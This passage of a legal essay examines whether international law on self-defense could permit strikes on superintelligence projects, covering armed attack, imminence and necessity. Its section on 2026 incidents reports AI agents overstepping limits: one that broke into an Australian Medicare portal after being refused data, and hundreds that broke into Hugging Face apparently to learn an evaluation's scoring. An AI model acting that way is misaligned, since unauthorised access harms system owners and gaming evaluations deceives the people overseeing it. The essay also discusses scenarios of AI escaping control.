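Some of these problems seem to go away if the AI is the attacker. Its developers may intend no harm, but a superintelligence might plan an attack on human beings.

The first problem is that the AI is not a state. Under *Nicaragua*, the acts of an armed band can be an armed attack if a state sent the band or was substantially involved in sending it. If a government used an AI system in its armed forces, lawyers would most naturally attribute the system's acts to that government, as with any other weapon, so the government's intentions would matter again. If an AI escaped everyone's control, no state would have sent it. Striking it could be compared to striking a terrorist group that operates from the builder's territory, which still means attacking a country that may not have attacked anyone.

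A more serious problem is that there may be no time when the AI is already attacking and a military strike can still stop it. During a training run, the supposed attacker does not exist yet. Bombing the data center then would prevent an attacker from coming into being, which is hard to describe as repelling its attack. After an escape, the attacker would exist, but it might have copied itself to computers in many countries, including the victim's own, so destroying the original data center might achieve nothing.

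### Recklessness and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Under criminal law, someone who fires a gun into a crowd for fun can be guilty of murder even if they had no particular victim in mind. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone, and his company continues to build it. One could say that AI companies are endangering eight billion people in the same way, and that their governments are not stopping them.

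Carelessly building a superintelligence may well be a serious wrong, but international law puts it in a different category from armed attack. States must take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause significant harm abroad. A state that fails to do so has to stop and repair the damage. Its neighbors may protest, sue if a court has jurisdiction, or take peaceful countermeasures such as suspending obligations they owe it under a trade treaty, but they may not use force. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that even a wrongful use of force does not entitle third states to respond with force unless it amounts to an armed attack, so it would be odd if carelessness entitled them to.

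Developing nuclear weapons is not in itself an armed attack, even though a state that builds them exposes the rest of the world to some risk of catastrophe through accident or miscalculation, without its neighbors' agreement. When the United States complained about Nicaragua's military buildup, the ICJ answered that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that secretly builds a bomb breaks the treaty without attacking anyone.

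Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that the Charter does little to regulate preparation for war, especially when it involves new technology such as military AI. Some preparations, such as massing ammunition along a border, can be unlawful threats of force. By analogy, a government that announced it was building an ASI to subdue its rivals might violate Article 2(4) by threatening them, but a threat alone is not an armed attack. Lubin considers the present law inadequate, but the remedies he discusses are treaties, nonbinding standards and broader readings of existing obligations.

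The nuclear comparison is flawed because a warhead stays in its silo until someone decides to use it, and that use counts as the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building and running a superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, even if no one decided to use it as a weapon.

The best argument that building a superintelligence can count as an armed attack seems to be an analogy with a device that is certain to kill everyone an hour after its owner switches it on. Many lawyers would probably find a way to call switching it on an attack, and refusing to do so only because the owner had no particular country in mind would be pedantic.

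The argument depends heavily on the word "certainly", though. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey is far from certain that even AI development as a whole will end in disaster. Developers have also completed many training runs, each larger than any before it, without a catastrophe. Their work looks more like a dangerous experiment than like the device. To treat a training run as an attack, a government would have to show that that particular run was very likely to end in disaster, and nobody knows how to show that yet.

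### Who is the victim, and who may ask for help?

An international coalition would probably want to rely on collective self-defense. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that, besides an armed attack, this requires the victim state to declare that it has been attacked and to ask for help. Another state may not intervene based only on its own assessment.

The United States had a weak case on both points. It began its operations against Nicaragua in 1981, but El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack and request American help until August 1984, when the case was already before the Court. As late as April of that year, El Salvador's representative complained to the Security Council of foreign intervention without mentioning an armed attack. Honduras spoke of aggression but did not mention a request to the United States, and Costa Rica stressed its neutrality. The United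 States never reported its supposed self-defense to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires. The Court inferred from this that the states concerned had not behaved as though there were an armed attack.

If an ASI threatens everybody, almost 200 states are possible victims, and a coalition could surely find one willing to make the declaration and the request. Suppose New Zealand declares that a training run in Russia is an armed attack on New Zealand and asks the United States for help. This meets both conditions, but it still isn't enough, because declaring the training run an armed attack doesn't make it one. The members of the coalition could instead each claim to be defending themselves. They would then need no declaration or request, but each would have to prove an armed attack on itself.

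Nor can the coalition claim to act at humanity's request. Humanity is not a state and has no government that could make one.

The citizens of the state building the superintelligence would die along with everyone else, but only their own government could ask for help on their behalf, and it denies that there is any danger. If the government changed its mind, its consent would make a claim of self-defense unnecessary.

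The ICJ treated what states did and said at the time as evidence of whether they believed an attack had occurred. A government that permits large training runs at home, as the US government does, could hardly claim that a similar run abroad was an armed attack. It would first have to stop its own companies from doing such runs, which Yudkowsky's plan requires anyway.

### What governments said about the break-ins of 2026

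AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026 without being told to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one of the best-documented cases. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

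Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable" and expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He was especially annoyed that OpenAI had waited until September 10 to tell the government, which it did by emailing a public inbox for reports of security vulnerabilities.

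The government treated the access as a cybersecurity incident. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the access "unauthorised" and the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government set up a taskforce to review its procedures and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports a threat of "legal consequences". The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

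In their reported statements, the ministers don't call the break-in a use of force or an armed attack, or accuse the United States of anything. Albanese could have done so while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly, since he described the hack in a speech there, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

The incident is weak evidence of how a government would classify an AI agent that killed people. A foreign spy who had done the same things to the portal would not have committed an armed attack either, and Australia has good reasons to avoid a dispute with its most important ally.

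The incident is somewhat more relevant to the idea of the AI as the attacker. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and Marles said it had decided to "scale the fence". Both men spoke as if the agent had acted on its own, and OpenAI agreed that its models "took actions we did not intend". But Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, and the government held the company responsible.

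The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much larger. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part during a cyber evaluation in July, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored. Both companies are American, so the US government had no foreign attacker to accuse. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

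Governments could in principle change the meaning of "armed attack" to cover such cases. The ICJ accepted in *Nicaragua* that a state's reliance on a new exception might help change customary law if other states shared its view. But the court gave weight only to legal claims, not to political reasons for intervening. The break-ins of 2026 could therefore count as practice in favor of a wider definition only if some government had claimed that one of them was an armed attack, and none is known to have done so.

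## How far can the requirement of an imminent attack be stretched?

Training a superintelligence is not an armed attack under current law. If courts treated its escape as one, how early other states could lawfully act to prevent the escape would depend on the meaning of "imminent", which lawyers dispute.

A hypothetical timeline makes the rival standards easier to compare. A state orders a few hundred thousand advanced chips, builds a data center for them, and starts a training run that will take some months. Toward the end of the run, the state comes close to having a system that can improve itself and might become far more capable within weeks.

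### The *Caroline* formula

On the strictest, most literal reading of Article 51, a state may use force only once an attack has begun. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, counts an attack as begun even if it has not yet hurt anyone, which would cover a missile in flight.

Most arguments for acting earlier go back to the 1837 attack on the steamboat *Caroline*. During a rebellion in British Canada, American sympathizers took over the boat and, the British believed, used it to ship weapons to the rebels. On December 29, militia under Royal Navy command crossed into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Two people died, as Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, recalled in his *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2017). Daniel Webster,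 the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy accepted this test in 1842 and maintained that the attack had met it.

The incident is an odd precedent for attacks that have not yet begun, because the rebellion was already under way and no general treaty banned war at the time. Roscini notes that lawyers still debate whether customary law permits anticipatory self-defense. If it does, he thinks the expected attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

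Yudkowsky and Soares want a request and a warning before any strike. Both are sensible, but a danger that leaves time for them is not yet "instant", as Webster's formula requires. Their strike would meet the formula only if time ran out after the warning.

### The last window of opportunity

A victim's last chance may come long before the attack. A kidnapper might plan to kill his prisoner on Friday but fall asleep within her reach on Monday. If she can escape only by injuring him then, few people would say she must wait until Friday.

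Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, built a legal test on this idea. Kevin Jon Heller explains and criticizes it in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). Under the test, a state may strike first if the other side can attack, has decided to attack, and will soon be impossible to stop. The attack may be months away, but it must be "almost certainly going to occur".

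In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, although neither claimed that Iran could already attack Israel with nuclear weapons. Schmitt then argued that force could be justified if a state was likely to get the capability soon, especially if it could hide a finished weapon deep underground. Heller objects that nobody knows whether "soon" means a week or a year. It is also unclear whether a state with weaker bombs may strike earlier than the United States, which can destroy deeper bunkers.

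Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, points out that even on the last-window reading, Israel would have had to show that Iran's leaders had irrevocably committed themselves to launching a nuclear attack once they had the bomb. No one has produced concrete evidence of this.

The last-window test also has little support among governments. Heller counts four states that have claimed a right to act on it: the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and, by implication, Israel. In 2019, the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement declared that Article 51 "is restrictive" and should stay as it is, and they condemned the doctrine of pre-emptive attack. Heller slightly overstates their position when he says they have explicitly rejected the test, since their declaration doesn't mention it, but they clearly haven't accepted it.

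### The Bethlehem principles

A third approach replaces the single question of timing with a list. Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, proposed rules for attacks by nonstate groups such as Al Qaeda. Daniel Bethlehem had been the British Foreign Office's legal adviser, and he drew on discussions among government and military lawyers from several countries. To judge whether an attack is imminent, he would consider:

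- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do if nobody acted
- whether there will be later chances to act effectively with less harm to others

Wright adopted this list for the British government in 2017. He also endorsed Bethlehem's view that an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows where it will happen or what form it will take, as long as there is a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it. The human rights group Rights Watch (UK) objected in *Most significant shift in a generation* that the law requires a specific, identifiable threat.

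Advocates of force against AI projects might like this approach, because they can't say how a superintelligence would kill people either, and the list expressly includes the scale of the harm. But Wright was talking about terrorists whose plans are incomplete or secret, and he wanted clear evidence that someone was planning and directing attacks against Britain. An AI laboratory that fears losing control of its own system isn't planning an attack, so accepting less detailed evidence doesn't help the advocates' case. Wright also said that Britain absolutely did not claim a right to use force to "prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". Destroying a half-built data center would clearly be that kind of force.

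### The High-Level Panel of 2004

After the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel of senior statesmen and officials to consider the rules on force. The American Society of International Law's *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel* reports that the panel accepted self-defense against an imminent attack. The panel then asked whether a state could also act alone against a more distant threat. It answered that good arguments and good evidence for preventive action "should be put to the Security Council", which can authorize such action. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, Washington had hoped the panel would widen the right of self-defense and feared it would narrow it, but the panel did neither.

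The panel added that if the Council refuses, there will by definition be time for other strategies, such as persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. This is a good answer when a dangerous state is slowly building up its army. It works less well for a superintelligence, because the panel's division of labor relies on being able to see a threat move from distant to imminent, and a superintelligence that looks like a distant threat could be beyond anyone's control a month later.

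### When each standard would permit a strike

The table applies the five standards to the timeline, still assuming that the feared disaster would count as an armed attack.

| Standard | Ordering chips | Building the data center | Training | Close to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | No | No | No | No |
| *Caroline* formula | No | No | No | Only if disaster is unavoidable and no time remains |
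| Last window | No | Only on the looser test, against a builder committed to attack | Against a builder committed to attack, if later strikes would fail | Same as during training |
| Bethlehem principles | No | No | Very doubtful | Possibly, with good evidence of a likely attack |
| High-Level Panel | Security Council only | Security Council only | Security Council only | Self-defense if the attack is imminent |

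Only the last-window test could permit force before the final step. The builder may move its chips underground, and a finished model can be copied to many other computers, so the last good opportunity to strike might come during construction, which is when Yudkowsky wants states to act.

But the test would require the builder to have decided to attack. A state that plans to subdue its rivals with an obedient superintelligence may have made that decision. If a builder instead loses control of its superintelligence, nobody has decided to attack anyone, so even the most permissive standard is not met, although everyone might die.

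An advocate could try to repair the test by treating a firm decision to build a superintelligence as a decision to attack. Building it would then have to make disaster almost certain, as Schmitt requires of an attack. Yudkowsky believes it would, but most AI researchers don't.

The table also depends on outsiders knowing how far the project has come. They can follow the early steps fairly well, because chip sales leave records and satellites can photograph large data centers. But from the outside, a training run that is close to producing a self-improving system may look the same as one that is not, and even the people running it may not know which it is. A nuclear program, even a secret one, involves more steps that outsiders can detect. According to media reports that Cohen and Shany cite in Just Security, Israeli intelligence had learned before the strikes on Iran that the country was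 making final preparations to test the assembly of a nuclear weapon.

If nobody can see the last safe moment, the *Caroline* formula would hardly ever permit a strike in time, because no government could show that the disaster was days away. The last-window test was meant to permit force only at the last moment, but under the same uncertainty it would permit force much earlier. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to fall in any month of a ten-month training run. A government that will accept only a 10% chance of being too late has to strike by the end of the first month, when it knows least about the system and has barely begun to negotiate. If it will accept no chance at all, it has to strike before the run begins.

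States could avoid this by agreeing on a limit they can observe, such as a maximum size for data centers, and setting it well below the point of danger. That may be wise, but exceeding the limit would not mean that an attack was imminent, so the right to enforce it would need a basis other than self-defense.

### Can a huge harm make up for a small chance?

Some American scholars have argued that the law should put less weight on how soon an attack is expected. Yoo (2004), a law professor who had worked in George W. Bush's Justice Department, argued in *Using Force* that the law should give more weight to the probability of an attack and the harm it would do. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 had argued along similar lines. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005) modeled states' decisions to attack "rogue" states and concluded that it may be proper, under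 certain conditions, to allow self-defense before a threat is imminent.

The judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, gave a simple numerical version, which Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* quotes to mock it. Suppose an enemy has a 50% chance of attacking after it finishes a military buildup, and the attack would cost the victim 100. The expected cost is 50. Striking today is rational if it would prevent the attack at a cost of less than 50 and no other defense is cheaper. The judge counted costs and benefits "to the nation", so harm to the people being bombed counts only as far as the attacking nation cares about them.

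This reasoning appeals to anyone who fears extinction. People buy insurance against unlikely fires, and a government would be reckless to ignore a 5% chance of losing its whole population just because 5% isn't "almost certain".

The requirement is stretched too far when the harm is so large that almost any probability of it would justify an attack. A 0.1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,300, more than twice as many as died on September 11, 2001. Nobody can tell a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a hundred thousand for a technology that doesn't exist yet. A government that wanted to bomb a rival's data center would therefore need very little evidence, and its critics could never show that its estimate was too high.

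If enough expected deaths could justify force, even the more reassuring forecasts would suffice. The Forecasting Research Institute's lowest median figure, a 0.08% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, comes to over 660,000 expected deaths. The same reasoning would allow China to attack American laboratories and non-nuclear states to attack nuclear-armed ones, since a nuclear arsenal also carries some small risk of killing an enormous number of people.

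Suppose governments could measure these risks perfectly and bombed every project with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. On average, 999 of every thousand projects they bombed would not have caused extinction. A determined defender of the formula would accept this because preventing one extinction is worth a thousand bombings, and the arithmetic is right if each strike removes the whole risk and kills fewer than 8.3 million people on average. But no legal system could survive a rule under which almost every attack turned out to have been unnecessary, and the states under attack would retaliate.

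Defenders can point out that the formula also counts the harm of the strike, including any risk of nuclear war, and counts only the part of the danger that the strike removes. This reply is fair and would rule out most strikes on nuclear powers. But it leaves weak countries open to attack because bombing them risks less harm, even though a data center in a country without missiles is no more dangerous than the same data center in a country that has them.

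Those who argue that a large enough harm can make up for a low probability can add a minimum, so that the size of the harm counts only if the probability is at least, say, 10% and the evidence is strong. That would stop the worst abuses, but it would also give up most of their original argument.

A better reply is that extinction leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. The law can make a threatened state wait because the state, or at least its allies, will usually survive the first attack and can then fight back. Waiting does far more harm if it means that everyone dies. Some lawyers already take a version of this argument seriously for other threats. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* describes growing challenges to a strict time limit in cases of terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, where waiting could be catastrophic.

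This is a good reason to let a government act earlier when it has strong evidence that a disaster is coming, but a much weaker reason to let it act on little evidence, because mistakes would be so common. Crooked Timber's *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004) makes a related objection to Richard Posner. Perfectly rational people could judge each war on its merits, but real people may do better with a general rule against preemptive war. Their calculations are especially unreliable when a catastrophe is improbable and its consequences are incalculable.

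### Which peaceful means would have to fail?

Even without the requirement of imminence, a strike would be lawful only if force were necessary. Roscini treats imminence mainly as evidence of necessity. The closer an attack is, the less likely it is that peaceful means could still stop it.

The alternatives he lists include negotiations, economic sanctions, law enforcement and cyber defenses that fall short of force. A state doesn't have to try them first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. It would normally have to demand that the other side stop, unless that would be pointless. It must also hold back once the Security Council has taken effective measures to keep the peace.

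Other governments have more alternatives to force at earlier stages of a project. While the builder is ordering chips from abroad, the countries that make them can refuse to sell. This is much safer than bombing, so force would almost never be necessary at that stage, except perhaps against a state that makes its own chips. During construction, other governments could share their evidence of the danger, impose sanctions, offer the builder a share in the benefits of safer AI, or offer to halt their own projects under mutual inspection.

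The offer of a mutual halt matters most, because a government that bombed a rival's data center while its own companies kept training could not credibly say it had no peaceful options left.

During the training run, outsiders could ask the host government to send in the police. This would be realistic if a private company was defying its own government. If the government itself was running the project, outsiders could only make demands and threaten sanctions, which often take years to work. An advocate of force could then fairly say that peaceful means were too slow. But this argument would be much more convincing from a government that had started negotiating during construction than from one that had known about the construction and waited.

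At present, a government that fears an attack in 2029 can't easily claim in 2021 that force is its last resort, because it still has eight years to try other things. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard propose using a sufficiently advanced AI system to forecast whether force would be the last resort in 2029. If the forecast showed that it would be, and that acting sooner would do less harm, the state could lawfully act in 2021. They accept that this is not the law today.

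The proposal is ingenious, but it seems to assume away the reason for waiting. Governments change, treaties succeed unexpectedly and dangerous projects run out of money, and a forecast eight years ahead is worst at predicting such events. Roscini doubts that anyone can turn necessity into computer code at all, since it depends on which alternatives are "reasonably" available in a particular context. He does think that AI could help officials estimate whether a crisis will turn into an attack. Relying on an AI's advice would also be awkward in this case, because the reason for bombing the data center would be that AI is not trustworthy.

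### Is a strike that only delays the project necessary?

A strike might destroy the chips but not the knowledge of how to build a superintelligence. The builder could buy new chips and start again, probably underground, so the strike might delay the project by only a few years.

Roberto Ago, who wrote the UN International Law Commission's reports on state responsibility, held that the purpose of self-defense must be to repel an attack and prevent it from succeeding, "and nothing else", as Roscini recounts. It seems that a strike can still be necessary even if it only delays the attack by a few years, because the law does not demand permanent safety. A country that destroys an invader's bridges is defending itself even if the invader can rebuild them.

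But a delay helps only if it makes extinction less likely. Two extra years might save everyone if governments used them to agree on a halt, or if researchers used them to learn how to control a superintelligence. The bombing could also make things worse by convincing the builder that it needed a superintelligence to be safe from further bombing. Historians still argue about whether Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor slowed Iraq's nuclear program or pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret one.

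The claim that time will help is in some tension with the claim that there was no time to try anything peaceful. Both can be true, but only if the disaster was close when the strike took place and the builder might be more willing to negotiate afterwards. People who have just been bombed are not usually more willing to negotiate. If the builder refused, the attacker would have to strike again every few years, and each strike would need its own proof that an attack was imminent and that nothing else would stop it.

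Other builders are a bigger problem for the claim of necessity. If rivals are only months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, destroying one company's data center would mostly change who builds the superintelligence, and the danger would return within months. A strike on one project would give lasting protection only if the other builders had already stopped.

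## Did the law of self-defense change after 9/11, and could fear of AI change it again?

The tests of armed attack, imminence and necessity come largely from custom, which can change. After September 11, 2001, most governments came to accept that a state may defend itself against a terrorist group, but they did not accept preventive war, which a strike on an AI project would require. The change after 2001 therefore only partly supports the argument that states could rewrite the law of self-defense again to allow such strikes, which present law does not.

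### How states change the rules on force

A customary rule usually begins to change when a state does something the rule seems to forbid and argues that the law permits it. Other states then copy it, protest or keep quiet. If enough of them act on the new claim for long enough and believe it is law, the rule changes.

The reason a state gives matters as much as what it does. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception already in the rule confirms the rule. Such a state is not arguing that the rule should change.

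A secret attack is hardly any evidence that the law has changed. Almost no government protested when Israel destroyed the suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, but this does not mean they consented to preventive strikes. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018 and offered no legal justification at the time, so other states had no legal claim to accept or reject.

Other states' silence is hard to interpret even when the attacker gives its reasons. A government may say nothing because it agrees, because the attack is far away, or because it doesn't want to annoy the United States. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, warn against treating the support of a few leading states and the silence of the majority as enough to make new law.

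### What states accepted after September 2001

Al Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on September 11. The next day the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks and recognized the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" in its preamble. Resolution 1373 reaffirmed that right on September 28 and ordered every state to cut off terrorists' funding. Neither resolution specified whom the United States could attack, or expressly authorized force. NATO's members invoked Article 5 of their treaty, under which an attack on one is an attack on all, for the first time. They made this conditional on proof that the attack had come from abroad, and by October 2 they were satisfied that it had. American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan five days later.

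Until then, the accepted view tied self-defense to an attack by a state or by fighters a state had sent. Al Qaeda was a private group, and nobody claimed that Afghanistan's Taliban rulers had ordered the hijackings. The United States and Britain were nonetheless fairly cautious in the letters reporting their operations to the Council. According to Brunnée and Toope, both letters stressed the Taliban's support for Al Qaeda, which kept their legal case close to the old rule on states substantially involved in an attack.

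The law has moved further since then. Brunnée and Toope, who are generally skeptical of claims that self-defense has expanded, think it is now widely accepted that private groups can commit armed attacks. But they add that the older view kept considerable support until Islamic State seized parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, so the change took more than a decade.

The law is also less settled when the group operates from a state that had nothing to do with the attack. In *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, Marxsen and Peters summarize a book in which three scholars reached three different answers to this question. One of them, Dire Tladi, concluded that force against such an "innocent" state is unlawful.

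### "Unwilling or unable"

The United States and some of its allies have proposed a rule for this case, which Deeks and Elena Chachko describe in their survey *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* Under the rule, if a private group has carried out an armed attack from the territory of another state, and that state is unwilling or unable to deal with the group, the victim may use force there without that state's consent.

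This is a big step, because under the older law the victim could respond to a state's failure to stop such a group only with peaceful countermeasures. The new test makes self-defense harder, as some lawyers say it does, only if one already accepts that the victim may attack a group on the territory of an uninvolved state. In that case the test adds a requirement, because the victim must first ask whether the local government could handle the problem.

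In the 1970s, Israel argued that it could use force in Lebanon because Lebanon was unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory, and the Security Council denounced its interventions. Deeks complained in *Unwilling or Unable* that states and scholars had said little about what this test requires. She supports having such a test, but as Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) notes, she admitted that she had found no cases of states clearly following it out of a sense of legal obligation.

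The most public use of the test was in Syria. Islamic State was attacking Iraq from Syrian territory, and Iraq had asked for help, but Syria had not agreed to foreign airstrikes. In a September 2014 letter, the United States told the UN that Syria "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively". Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* quotes the passage at length. Canada, Turkey and Australia sent similar letters in 2015.

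Other members of the coalition were more careful. After Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the Security Council adopted resolution 2249, which called for "all necessary measures" against the group but only "in compliance with international law", so it did not settle the legal question. Germany and Belgium then justified their part in the campaign by saying that Islamic State held Syrian territory over which Syria had lost effective control. That claim is much narrower, since few terrorist groups govern territory.

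In 2016, Chachko and Deeks counted ten states that had explicitly endorsed the test: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They thought Belgium, Iran and South Africa had endorsed it implicitly. Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela objected, and the positions of several others were ambiguous.

Brunnée and Toope reviewed the same evidence and found only five states that supported the test: the United States, Israel, Australia, Turkey and, with some hesitation, Britain. They hesitated because Britain's prime minister had used the phrase in public, but Britain had never used it in its letters to the Council. Britain's Attorney General later said that "a number of states" accepted the test and cited the Chachko and Deeks survey, which counts Britain among them because of the prime minister's remarks.

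By contrast, the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement rejected any reinterpretation of Article 51 in 2016 and again in 2019, though their declaration doesn't mention the test. Brunnée and Toope also claim that no state from Africa, Latin America, or central or east Asia had joined the debate except through the Movement. This overstates the case, because three of the four objectors in the survey are Latin American. But they seem right in their main conclusion that a handful of mostly Western states, however powerful, cannot make a general rule that well over a hundred others have declined to adopt.

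Russia's statements show that a government's view can depend on who is being bombed. In 2002 President Vladimir Putin complained of territories whose governments were "unable or unwilling" to fight terrorists, and named Georgia's Pankisi Gorge, where Chechen rebels were hiding. In 2014, when the territory was that of its ally Syria, Russia said that foreign forces needed either the local government's consent or the UN Security Council's approval.

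### What they did not accept

The Bush administration wanted a second change. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002 said the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to rogue states and terrorists who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. The same document said other nations should not use preemption as a pretext for aggression, but it did not explain who would decide what counted as a pretext.

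The governments that fought the Iraq war did not rest their formal case on the new doctrine of preventive self-defense. *America's Airstrikes on Iran*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes preventive self-defense as an argument that the United States tried without success in 2003. In its letter to the Security Council, the United States did mention defending itself, but it relied mainly on resolutions from 1990 and 1991. It argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire, and that this revived the Council's earlier permission to use force. Britain relied on that argument alone. Its Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had privately advised that international law gives no right to preempt dangers beyond an imminent attack. The doctrine can hardly have become custom if even the closest American ally wouldn't use it in the war that should have been its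 test case.

The United States had once been wary of such a doctrine. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles within range of Washington, but the Kennedy administration chose not to claim self-defense. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later explained that if a threatening deployment were enough to justify self-defense, each state would decide for itself when to use force, and its decision would be "not subject to intelligent criticism". This objection is stronger for a half-built data center, which is a less obvious threat than a nuclear missile.

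### From Osirak to Iran

When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, it openly claimed self-defense against nuclear weapons that Iraq had not yet built. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, and the United States voted for the resolution.

The reaction was much milder when Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, and again from February 28, 2026. Britain told the Council in June 2025 that the United States had acted to "alleviate" the threat from Iran's nuclear program, but did not say whether the strikes were lawful. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes the leaders of Canada and Australia, who on the first day of the 2026 war supported the United States in acting to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand avoided judging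 whether the attack was legal. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that Spain and Italy rejected it, France criticized it, and China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

Someone arguing for a new right to preventive force could cite Canada and Australia, but a government can support the aim of a strike without calling it lawful, and some governments openly made that distinction. Belgium's foreign minister called the 2026 operation "justified for global security" while admitting that it "does not comply with the norms". Such a statement supports this particular war without weakening the rule against it.

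Israel and the United States, which attacked Iran, didn't ask for a new rule either. Israel said it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. The American ambassador to the UN described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks, while President Trump said Iran was going to attack first. The fullest American explanation, the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), came out almost two months into the war. It calls the operation the latest round of an ongoing conflict, fought both at Israel's request and in America's defense. ThePrint reports that the memo cites attacks by Iranian proxies and Iran's 2024 missile strikes on Israel, as well as Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons.

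Claiming an ongoing conflict helps a government that can't show that an attack is imminent. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) presents law professor Geoff Corn's argument that a state already at war does not have to prove a new imminent threat before each operation. Corn relies on an American legal adviser who had said this about armed groups, so applying it to Iran goes further than the adviser did. The argument wouldn't help justify an attack on an AI project in a country with which the attacker is at peace.

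Most international lawyers who commented thought the 2026 strikes on Iran were unlawful. More than a hundred signed a letter, reprinted in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn* (2026), calling the strikes a clear violation of the UN Charter. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, told Middle East Eye that an Iranian attack had not been imminent even on the broadest understanding of the term. There were dissenters, including a writer in Just Security who thinks the critics are more certain than such a complicated conflict allows. Experts were more divided over the June 2025 strikes. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls them "manifest violations", while an expert in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* thought their legality depended on whether Iran was assembling a weapon.

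The mild reactions could still weaken the law over time. Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) argues that by avoiding the word "unlawful", Western governments lent support to a theory with "no limiting principle", since any state might develop threatening capabilities someday. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) answers that law-breaking creates new custom only if it advances a rule that would apply to every state, and that neither attacker proposed one. This argument better explains what has happened so far. But if governments react as mildly to the next few preventive strikes, they may start to treat such strikes as permitted, and the reasons the attackers gave in 2026 will then matter less.

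### Would an AI disaster be another September 11?

If an AI killed thousands of people, the shock would be similar to that of 9/11, and the Security Council showed in 2001 that it can respond to such a shock within a day. The most powerful governments would also share an interest in preventing a second disaster. The United States and China disagree about which armed groups are terrorists, but an AI that no one controls would threaten both.

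The third similarity is that the danger may come from a private organization whose government won't restrain it. If a company were about to build a superintelligence and its government refused to intervene, other states could call that government unwilling, much as the United States did with Syria.

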